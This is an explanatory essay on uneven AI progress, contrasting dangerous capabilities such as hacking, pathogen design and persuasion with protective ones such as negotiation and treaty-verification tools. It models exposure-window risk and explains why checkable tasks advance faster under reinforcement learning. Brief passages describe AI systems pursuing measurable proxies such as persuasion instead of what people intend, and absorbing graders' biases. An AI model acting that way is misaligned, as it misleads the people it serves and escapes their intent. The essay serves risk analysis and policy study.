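# Differential Progress in the Dangerous and Coordination Capabilities of AI

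## What does it mean for AI to progress unevenly across domains?

AI systems improve at different kinds of work at different speeds. A capability domain is a group of tasks that draw on related skills, such as virology, hacking or negotiation, and a model may advance quickly in one domain while it barely improves in another. Much of this unevenness is harmless, but it becomes a safety concern when AI progresses quickly in domains that make destruction easier and slowly in those that would help people agree with each other, contain dangerous technology, or foresee threats.

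Computer security and diplomacy illustrate this unevenness. A current AI model can search the code of a large program for flaws that would let an intruder in, far faster than a person could read the same code, and whoever asked for the search can use the result that day. In diplomacy, one example is ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, a negotiation aid that draws on oral histories collected by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) and the US State Department's published record of past foreign policy to suggest strategies and anticipate how the other side might respond. It won a hackathon in 2025, and ADST describes it as still in a testing phase.

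It is hard to tell how many governments have gone further. Vaswani (2026), in *AI reshaping diplomacy*, writes that governments around the world already use AI to model negotiating scenarios, but most of the column's examples are of other uses: translation and summaries at the State Department, a platform that gathered the views of thousands of Libyans during the 2020 peace process, and forecasts of refugee flows into Uganda. A better example comes from a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026), where an official of Germany's foreign office described AI support for negotiations. However, Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy*, surveyed 39 diplomats and found growing use of AI for communication and managing information, but little use of advanced applications such as predictive analytics. The sample is small,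 but the safest reading is that foreign ministries use AI mainly as an office tool and make little use of it in actual bargaining.

### Dangerous and protective capabilities

A dangerous capability is an AI ability that makes large-scale harm easier to cause. Examples include breaking into computer networks, helping someone design a pathogen or a chemical or nuclear weapon, and deceiving large numbers of people at once.

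A protective capability is an AI ability that helps people reach agreements, contain dangerous technology or plan ahead. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives many examples. Forecasting tools could warn of a coming danger. Screening systems could stop a malicious buyer from getting a new pandemic virus synthesised. Negotiation tools could use each party's private information confidentially to look for a deal they all prefer. An AI arms inspector could check treaty compliance without leaking the information it collects, which matters because a state may refuse human inspectors for fear of what else they will learn.

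The negotiation tool and the arms inspector are also examples of coordination capabilities, which are protective capabilities that help parties with different interests reach and keep agreements. Forecasting and virus screening mostly protect in other ways, but the categories overlap. For example, a forecasting system that two rivals both trust could bring their expectations closer together and make a deal easier to reach.

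Some abilities are both dangerous and useful for coordination, and persuasion is the clearest example. A system that can persuade a particular person could help a mediator get a militia leader to accept a ceasefire, but it could also help a swindler empty someone's bank account or a government talk its public into a war. The ability to find software flaws can also help or harm depending on who uses it and why, since the people who maintain a program want the list of flaws as much as an attacker does.

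Coordination itself can do harm. Forethought warns that better coordination tools could let a small clique gain and hold power at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments carry a further risk, because they make threats believable as well as promises, and the parties might race to extort one another.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, questions whether "defensive technology" is a usable category. A missile shield can help an attacker, because a country safe from retaliation can strike first at less risk. Vaccines can too, because an attacker who is immune can spread a disease to victims who are not. In Nielsen's experience, some well-informed people call a technology "obviously" defensive while others call the same technology "obviously" offensive. Nielsen grants that existing technology is often easy to sort (flame-retardant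 building materials indisputably reduce risk), but finds sorting hard when it depends on what a new technology will do over decades. That seems fair, and the labels "dangerous" and "protective" describe only the main effect an ability is likely to have in the world as it stands. People who rely on these labels will probably have to revise some of them.

### Four meanings of "gap"

The claim that AI's dangerous capabilities are ahead of its protective ones could mean any of four things. Today's models may do harder tasks in the dangerous domain than in the protective one (level). Dangerous capabilities may be improving faster (rate). They may become good enough to matter sooner (order of arrival). Or people may already rely on them while protective capabilities are still limited to laboratories or pilot projects (use).

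AI can be better at one skill while improving faster at another. Suppose an AI model can both attack software and repair it. Each skill can be measured by its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon starts at 1 hour for attacks and 8 hours for repairs. The attack horizon doubles every 4 months and the repair horizon every 8, so after $t$ months they are $2^{t/4}$ and $8 \times 2^{t/8}$ hours.

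| Month | Attack horizon | Repair horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 128 hours |

The model is better at repairing than at attacking for the first two years, but its attack skill grows faster from the start. Whether the danger or the protection arrives first depends on how good each skill has to be before it makes a difference, which the two curves don't show. Suppose attacks become a serious danger at a horizon of 16 hours, while repairs need a horizon of 64 hours because each repair has to work with everything else that relies on the program. Then the danger arrives in month 16 and the protection in month 24, even though the model's repair horizon in month 16 is still twice its attack horizon.

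If organisations take another year to install the repair system and trust it, they are not protected until month 36. The exposure window, the time between a danger becoming available and protection against it being in use, is then 20 months. Eight of those months come from the repair capability arriving after the dangerous one. The other twelve are adoption lag, the time between a capability existing and people relying on it. A better model would not by itself remove this lag.

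All of this assumes that an hour of attacking is comparable to an hour of repairing, which is doubtful even within software and much more so between software and diplomacy. But the arithmetic does show how little one kind of evidence settles about the others. A test on which models improve faster at hacking than at negotiation is evidence about rates of improvement, but it does not establish which ability will matter first or whether anyone will use it.

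### Capability, application and adoption

Two steps, application and adoption, separate what a model can do from what people get out of it. The capability is the model's skill, such as summarising a hundred position papers without dropping a crucial reservation. An application makes that skill usable by adding the right documents, an interface, software that feeds the model its task in steps, and some safeguard for secrets. Adoption happens when people come to rely on the application in their work.

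Once an AI capability exists, building tools with it can take little time or money. Kruchoski's *Leading from the Edge* describes a six-hour hackathon at which ten teams of American diplomats built ten working tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. None of the tools needed a software developer, and all ran on systems the State Department already had. Vaswani reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, used open-source software to build a searchable "second brain" of speeches and transcripts.

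Tools for live negotiations are harder to develop, partly for reasons that better language skills would not fix. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports three obstacles that Charlie Posniak of Harvard's Belfer Center named at a panel in February 2026. Parties change their strategies in response to one another, they deliberately misstate their positions, and when many parties are involved it is unclear what would count as success, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool has helped. Posniak's project, described on the Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft* page, is still developing its tools.

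Adoption is another factor. At the same panel, Robyn Scott, who runs Apolitical, a company that trains public servants, described a survey of 5,000 public servants. More than 90% saw huge possibilities for AI in the public sector, but only 26% said they understood their own country's ethical frameworks for it. Scott added that most pilot projects are not systematically evaluated. The diplomats whom Mamakou and colleagues surveyed pointed to insufficient training and resources, and to ethical and legal worries. In December 2025, the Belfer Center (2025) was still urging the State Department to build a secure, department-wide system that would include negotiation modelling.

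Dangerous capabilities tend to get through these steps more easily. An attacker needs nobody's approval and can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten. A foreign ministry needs a far more reliable tool, and a treaty-verification system has to satisfy several governments that distrust each other before it is useful. So even if AI improved at the same speed in both groups of domains, a gap in use would probably open.

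### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first named this idea in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, calling it differential technological development. Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and profitable, a ban on it will probably not hold everywhere, and that for something like a self-replicating nanomachine, a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanomachines should be ready before many independent powers can attack with them.

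The same paper counts superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, which seems odd today. It argues that superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Whether AI as a whole should come early or late therefore depends partly on what it becomes good at first.

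Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Their term, differential intellectual progress, means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, Muehlhauser took this to mean that work on safety should outpace work on capabilities, which treats capability as one thing and counts all of it as risky. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) extended the idea to philosophy, education and social institutions for cooperation. It also warned that if only some people slow down to reflect while others race ahead, the reflective ones have less say in the outcome. According to the EA Forum's entry *Differential progress*, Bostrom's later writings count institutional designs and even ideologies as "technology",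 which makes the various terms nearly equivalent.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, brought the idea into ordinary innovation policy with *Differential technology development* (2022). They took climate change as their model, since governments have curbed emissions partly by advancing low-emission technologies. They distinguish three sorts of risk-reducing technology: defensive technologies, safety technologies, and substitutes, which do the job of a riskier technology (as a wind farm does the job of a coal plant). The approach requires its users to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing. The researchers judge that both are "sometimes viable", which is probably right. *Science and Public Policy* published the peer-reviewed version in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

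Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the strategy to AI's own capabilities. It uses the term "differential AI development" for slowing developments within AI that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Neither Bostrom, in his early enthusiasm for superintelligence, nor Muehlhauser, in contrasting safety with capability, allowed for this distinction among AI capabilities.

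Forethought distinguishes between shaping AI applications and shaping AI paradigms. Shaping applications means changing which uses of AI mature early, for example by getting a good negotiation tool built sooner than the market would. Shaping paradigms means changing how people build AI, for example by favoring agents that combine a language model with surrounding software, whose steps people can follow fairly well, over agents trained end to end. Shaping paradigms may have more influence, because later developers build on existing foundations. But paradigms are also harder to shift, since rich companies often develop the dominant ones, and pushing for a new one could speed up AI as a whole. The distinction is blurry because an application sometimes becomes the foundation for the next generation of AI.

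The other division is between speeding up some technologies and slowing down others. Forethought would include some slowing down but expects speeding up to achieve more, for two reasons. Hardly anyone objects to a better pandemic monitor, whereas delaying a technology antagonizes the people building it. A single team can also speed up a technology on its own, while a delay fails if even one competitor continues.

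Nielsen is less willing to dismiss delay. A lock is worth having even though it does not stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have held back some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban. Nielsen also points to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML since 2018 to restrict its sales to China, and rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. The disagreement with Forethought is smaller than it looks, because ASML controls a step that everyone else needs, and delay can work for years where such a chokepoint exists. Forethought's argument is much stronger for a dangerous skill in an AI model that anyone can download, because no similar chokepoint exists there.

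## Why does it matter which capabilities arrive first?

Trying to change the order in which capabilities arrive makes sense only if the order affects how much harm people suffer. The argument that it does assumes that some capabilities let a few people do enormous harm, that others reduce that harm, and that the risk of a catastrophe accumulates while a dangerous capability is available without the matching protection. If these premises are true, getting protection a year earlier makes the world safer even if people would eventually have developed both anyway.

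### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The argument that a technology could give a few people that much power comes largely from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls (beneficial technologies) and some grey ones (mixed blessings and moderate harms). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball of any colour back, because people cannot uninvent a technology.

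Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining a different history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his imagined history, a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough. A government could try to keep the discovery secret, but physicists elsewhere would rediscover it, and no government could confiscate all the glass in the world. Very few people want to blow up a city, but Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds would each destroy at least one.

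The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

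The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. So modest AI help with a pathogen could be worse than a great deal of help with a weapon that kills fewer people.

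Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction, as an alternative to building defences, would cut this kind of risk by only about 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. Halving their number helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one, which is a narrow range compared with that uncertainty.

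Other vulnerabilities involve powerful states. Suppose that a new technology let whichever nuclear power struck first escape retaliation. Each side would then have a reason to attack first, even if neither wanted a war. Coordination capabilities might help, but better policing would not, because the states themselves would be the danger. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could create a similar trap, in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless.

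These thought experiments show only that such a technology is conceivable. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, goes further and thinks people will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. He admits that this belief rests on intuition, and suspects that physicists and chemists find it more natural than economists do because they have a better feel for how much power is hidden in matter.

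Nielsen also argues that whether something is a recipe for ruin can depend on what people developed before it. For example, long-range nuclear missiles in many countries' hands would be a different kind of threat if an effective missile shield already existed. Some recipes might be so hard to defend against that no order of development would help, and the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

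### The exposure window

In Bostrom's nuclear example, the vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, and closes when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. If protection cannot come first, Bostrom wants the period in between to be as short as possible, so that the world can survive it through other countermeasures or luck.

A simple model shows how the length of that gap affects the risk. Let $t_D$ be the date when the danger becomes available, $t_P$ the date when protection becomes possible, and $L$ the adoption lag. The exposure window is

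$$W = t_P - t_D + L.$$

If the result is negative, protection is already in use when the danger appears, and the window is zero. Now suppose that during the window there is a constant hazard $h$, the yearly rate at which catastrophes would occur. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-hW}.$$

For small risks this is very close to $h \times W$.

In an invented example, the danger arrives in month 12, protection becomes possible in month 24, and people need another 6 months to adopt it. The window is 18 months, or 1.5 years. With a hazard of 4% a year, the chance of catastrophe during that window is $1 - e^{-0.06}$, or about 5.8%.

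Shortening the window by a month cuts the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, however this is done. Delaying the danger by six months, developing the protection six months sooner and removing the adoption lag would each reduce the risk to 3.9%. Bostrom uses similar reasoning against scientists who say that if they don't develop a dangerous technology, somebody else will. Even if that is true, delaying it by a month can be worthwhile when every month without a defence carries a significant risk.

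The constant hazard is a simplification. Bostrom expects some dangerous technologies to require specialist skills and equipment at first, and to take several years to come within reach of an average person. If the hazard instead climbs steadily from zero to 8% a year over the 18 months, the average is still 4% and the total risk is still 5.8%. But closing the window six months early then removes the six most dangerous months, so the risk falls to 2.6%, compared with 3.9% under a constant hazard.

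The model also assumes that protection eventually comes and that it works completely. If it never comes, the 4% annual risk continues, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 17 years. Bostrom accepts that changing the order of development does not solve cases where destruction has a permanent advantage. For those, he considers much stronger global governance and policing, up to constant surveillance of everyone, which would create serious dangers of its own.

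### Would it be safer to speed everything up?

Faster AI progress could reduce the risk by shortening the dangerous window, but not if it raises the hazard too much. Suppose that all AI progress in the example doubles in speed but adoption still takes six months. The danger then arrives in month 6, and the protection becomes available in month 12 and is adopted by month 18. The window shrinks from 18 months to 12, and the risk falls from 5.8% to about 3.9%. But if faster progress also doubles the hazard, to 8% a year, the risk rises to about 7.7%. The risk would stay the same if the hazard rose to 6% a year, 1.5 times the original.

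Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a more general argument for speed. In their simplest model, the hazard $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$. The chance that civilisation survives indefinitely is $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is the hazard summed over all future time. Since technology passes through each level once, one can add up the same total level by level:

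$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

Here $\dot A$, the speed of progress, is in the denominator, so faster progress means less time at each level of technology and a smaller total risk. If no future level is safe enough, $X$ is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so speeding up still does not reduce the chance of survival. The exposure-window formula is a special case, with a hazard of $h$ during the window and zero outside it.

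This argument counts against stopping altogether. A disaster that returned the world to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. In their illustrative simulation, the hazard rises for about a century and then falls as people spend more on protection. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-term survival, which is about 65% without it, by only 0.7 percentage points.

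Their result requires every determinant of the hazard to speed up equally, and they give a counterexample where this does not happen. Suppose protection improves on a fixed schedule, so that by time $t$ it has divided the hazard by $(1+t)^2$, while dangerous technology grows as $(1+t)^k$. The hazard is then $(1+t)^{k-2}$. If $k$ is below 1, the total risk over all time is finite and civilisation has some chance of lasting. If somebody accelerates only the dangerous technology, raising $k$ above 1, the total becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. Differential development is meant to avoid this situation.

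In *On progress and prosperity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) accepts that progress has greatly improved people's lives but doubts that its overall speed matters much in the long run. He argues that people create almost all the problems that could permanently change humanity's future, so faster progress brings those problems forward at almost the same rate as the ability to cope with them. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, the next century would have been more pleasant, but the same things would have happened 100 years sooner. Christiano thinks it matters far more how fast people create problems relative to how fast they solve them, which is a reason to favor differential development over general acceleration.

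The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion by asking what will eventually end humanity. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines that all progress jumps ahead by a year. If an asteroid or the death of the sun ends humanity, the date stays the same, so people get an extra year at the high quality of life they have reached by then. If something people invent ends humanity, the invention also arrives a year sooner, and humanity loses a year. Ord doesn't try to settle which ending is more likely. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 per year, so natural disasters give little reason to hurry.

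Even if people create nearly all the risk, speed may still matter, because some risks come from having a technology and others from developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind state risk and the second transition risk. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous every year it exists, so it is safer to spend fewer years with one and no protection against it. A risky experiment may be equally dangerous whenever someone performs it, so performing it sooner doesn't change the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk with a hazard proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$, where $\zeta$ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of progress. Without a policy response, acceleration lowers the total risk if $\zeta$ is below 1, raises it if $\zeta$ is above 1, and makes no difference if $\zeta$ is 1.

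An adoption lag that does not shrink makes acceleration harder to justify. In the exposure-window example, doubling the speed of AI lowers the risk only if $\zeta$ is below about 0.6. Good safety policy makes acceleration easier to justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if a society is already making optimal sacrifices for safety, acceleration can reduce transition risk even when $\zeta$ is somewhat above 1. But they acknowledge that policy may not be optimal, and cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that it is far from optimal.

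### AI as the protection

Advanced AI could end other dangers, which would be a reason to want it sooner. Nick Beckstead modelled this in *Differential Technological Development* (2015), a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model uses a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, whose median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for 5 percentage points. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would make those other risks negligible.

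Each year that AI arrives sooner then removes about 0.16 percentage points of other risk, and five years remove about 0.82. To cancel that benefit, the risk from AI would have to rise by the same amount, from 5% to about 5.8%, a relative increase of 16.5%. Beckstead did not try to estimate how much the AI risk would really rise. If, for example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, each lost year of research would add 0.125 points. That is less than the 0.16 points removed, so hurrying would be slightly safer.

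Whether hurrying AI reduces total risk depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with all other risks combined. If they are equally dangerous, bringing AI forward by five years breaks even when it raises the risk from AI by 5.9% in relative terms. If AI is ten times as dangerous, the threshold is only 0.6%. The model therefore gives little support for haste to anyone who considers AI the main danger, unless extra time to prepare would barely reduce the risk from AI. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's estimates and listed many other limitations, including that the other risks will not be evenly spread over the century.

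The model also treats advanced AI as one thing with one arrival date. If AI can help people attack computer networks or make pathogens years before it can stop such attacks, speeding up AI also brings forward a period in which it adds to the other risks. The model can't show whether faster AI is safer unless it includes this exposure window.

All these calculations are about survival, but some people would accept more risk to get the benefits of AI sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are counted. For many settings of the model, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom explains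 in an introductory note that the paper does not address which timing would minimise existential risk, so it does not contradict the exposure-window argument. It does show that a longer window may seem acceptable to someone who puts enough weight on the benefits for people alive today.

### Asymmetric acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that technology can speed up while much of the rest of society does not. They call this asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. But people still need time to think, learn and talk to one another, and many institutions work to fixed schedules.

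They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

Institutions can be slow even when technology moves quickly. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Designing vaccines faster would not have shortened that notice period.

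In the exposure-window example, a tenfold acceleration would bring the danger in month 1.2 and the protection in month 2.4. If the adoption lag stayed at six months, the window would last 7.2 months, with the lag making up five-sixths of it. Further acceleration could shorten the window by at most 1.2 months. If the hazard stayed at 4% a year, the risk over the window would fall to 2.4%, but if the hazard also rose tenfold, the risk would be 21%.

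MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, and they expect AI advisers to help people make decisions. Their argument is a reason to work on the adoption of protective tools before the danger arrives, because in the model an institution that has already arranged to use a tool has a shorter lag, however fast AI advances.

### Which assumptions matter most

The disagreement about speed depends mainly on whether faster progress raises the yearly hazard and whether adoption keeps up. In the original example the risk was 5.8%. If AI progress doubles in speed, it becomes:

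| | Adoption also twice as fast (9-month window) | Adoption lag stays at 6 months (12-month window) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard stays at 4% a year | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Hazard doubles to 8% a year | 5.8% | 7.7% |

The 3.0% corresponds to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, in which everything speeds up and a given level of technology is no more dangerous per year than before. The 5.8% in the lower row corresponds to Christiano's view that the same problems and solutions would just come sooner. The right-hand column adds the slow institutions that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about.

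For AI, the right-hand column seems more realistic, because the slow uptake of AI in foreign ministries suggests that adoption will not speed up in proportion to the technology. The hazard is harder to judge. Widely available tools for hacking or making pathogens probably act mostly like an arsenal, dangerous for as long as they exist without a defence. But faster progress would also give attackers stronger tools during that time, which would raise the hazard by an unknown amount. The risk is therefore somewhere between 3.9% and 7.7%. Because this range includes the original 5.8%, we cannot tell from the model whether faster AI is safer overall.

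The argument about order does not depend on the answer to that question, because in all four cases the risk falls if protection arrives a month earlier and the timing of the danger stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves write that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. The argument would fail if no effective protection were possible, or if every advance in protection brought the danger forward by as much.

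## Why does AI improve faster at some things than at others?

AI tends to improve quickly at a task when a computer can check the result, examples are plentiful, feedback is fast, somebody will pay for the improvement and no physical work is involved. Hacking meets all of these conditions, while mediating a peace process meets almost none, so there is good reason to expect some dangerous capabilities to arrive before protective ones. But the conditions don't always favor dangerous capabilities, since making a pathogen fails several of them and repairing software meets most.

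### Whether a computer can check the result

A language model first learns from text that people have written, by predicting what comes next. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. When a program can check the answers, a common version works like this:

1. Developers collect problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
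2. The model makes several attempts at each problem.
3. The program gives each attempt a score, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model so that attempts like the above-average ones become more likely and attempts like the others become less likely.
5. The improved model tries again, often on harder problems.

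Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) links recent progress in maths and coding to this kind of practice.

The model learns nothing from a task if all 16 attempts fail, because every score then equals the average. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6% chance. So the training works best on tasks slightly beyond the model's current ability, and each improvement brings harder tasks within reach.

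Hacking suits this method very well. A developer can hide a secret string of characters on a test computer and have a program check whether the model has retrieved it. The method does not suit mediation, because it is unclear what the program should check. It could check whether the parties signed an agreement, but they might have signed without the mediator's help, or the agreement might collapse within a month.

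Developers can instead ask people or another AI model to grade the mediation. If a grader is right 60% of the time, good attempts pass 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. That is a difference of 20 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect check, so training needs many more attempts. If the grader's mistakes follow a pattern, such as favoring polite language, the model learns that pattern too.

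There is some evidence that this training has sped up progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability has accelerated compared with a straight-line trend from 2023 onward. Two separate trends fit those three measures best, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train them. But they also use more computation for each answer, so the training may not explain all of their faster improvement.

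### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano made a broader version of this argument in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies, but only when their results can be measured. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them work out what is true.

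Persuasion can be a dangerous capability, and a company can measure it within minutes by counting purchases or changed survey answers. Helping two parties reach an agreement they will still endorse in ten years is a protective capability with no comparable measure. (The computer scientist Wei Dai has a similar worry about philosophy, where people do not agree on what counts as a right answer.) Christiano fears that society will keep pursuing the measurable substitutes long after they have stopped reflecting what people want.

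The argument assumes that researchers have not found a way to make AI systems try to do what people intend, as *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) helps to show. Goals that are hard to measure may also still be measurable. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports an experiment in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Standard AI graders agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a fairly small model trained on the human ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and was about as consistent with the ratings as human peer reviewers are.

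This is encouraging for mediation, where experienced diplomats could supply the ratings. But Evans also found that scientists favored ideas resembling their own, and a model trained on their ratings would presumably learn that preference too. Expert ratings are better than nothing, but they are still a substitute for what turns out to be true, which is close to the problem Christiano described.

### Data and feedback

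There is sometimes more training data for protective capabilities than for dangerous ones. Governments classify the details of nuclear weapon designs, while the texts of most arms control treaties are public. A model can therefore learn to draft treaties from many real examples, but it would have far fewer examples of working bomb designs. However, treaty texts leave out much of what a negotiator needs to know, such as which concessions each side was secretly willing to make.

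Practice can partly replace human-written training data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. If so, domains where models can produce their own training data will gain an advantage. A model can practise hacking on any number of test computers, but a model that practises mediation on simulated negotiators may learn only how to handle the simulation.

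How much an AI model can practice a task also depends on how soon each attempt produces a result. Suppose an attempt to break into a test computer takes ten minutes. One copy of a model can then make more than 52,000 attempts a year, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a laboratory needs two weeks to grow a modified microbe and test it, one line of experiments produces 26 results a year. If it takes five years to see whether a peace agreement holds, a mediator gets only one result in that time. Historians may dispute that result, and nobody can rerun the same war many times with different mediators.

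Slow feedback therefore holds back some dangerous capabilities as well as protective ones. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics. In mathematics, researchers can check a candidate solution with negligible effort, so AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedical research, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. This delays the design of both new pathogens and treatments for them.

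### Money and physical work

AI companies have strong reasons to improve skills that many customers will pay for. Software engineering is one of them, and a model that understands programs well enough to fix their flaws can usually find flaws to exploit. Models therefore get better at hacking even if no company sets out to make them better at it. An AI arms inspector, by contrast, has few possible buyers. They are all governments or international bodies, and they may take years to agree on what they want.

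However, commercial spending sometimes does more for defence than for attack. Companies that lose money to hackers pay for better defences, and drug companies pay for better vaccines, while biological weapons have hardly any lawful buyers. But the same commercial research in biology can also supply some of the knowledge an attacker would need.

Physical work limits how much AI can speed up a project, even when AI does the thinking very well. Suppose a biology project takes four months of reading, planning and analysis and eight months of laboratory work. If AI reduced the four months to zero, the project would still take eight months, so it would go at most 1.5 times as fast.

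*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and to checking results. It draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a good deal of time spent checking AI output.

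These are scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of hypotheses could simply mean that ideas have become easier to generate. Still, other evidence points the same way. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied the messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that more than half of the average scientist's use was for reading and writing, which don't remove the need to run experiments.

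The need for physical work slows both attackers and defenders, but not always equally. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. So the need for physical work protects the public while an attacker is trying to make the virus, but slows the public's defence once the virus is spreading. In computer security, both sides work mostly with software, and Chan and colleagues think defences could keep pace with attacks.

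The conditions look roughly like this for two dangerous and two protective capabilities:

| | Hacking | Making a pathogen | Repairing software | Mediating peace talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Reliable | Little without a laboratory | Good, but tests miss some faults | None that people agree on |
| Public data | Plentiful | Substantial, with gaps | Plentiful | Treaty texts, few records of bargaining |
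| Feedback | Minutes | Weeks or longer | Minutes to days | Years |
| Commercial demand | High, through software work | Only for related medical research | High | Low |
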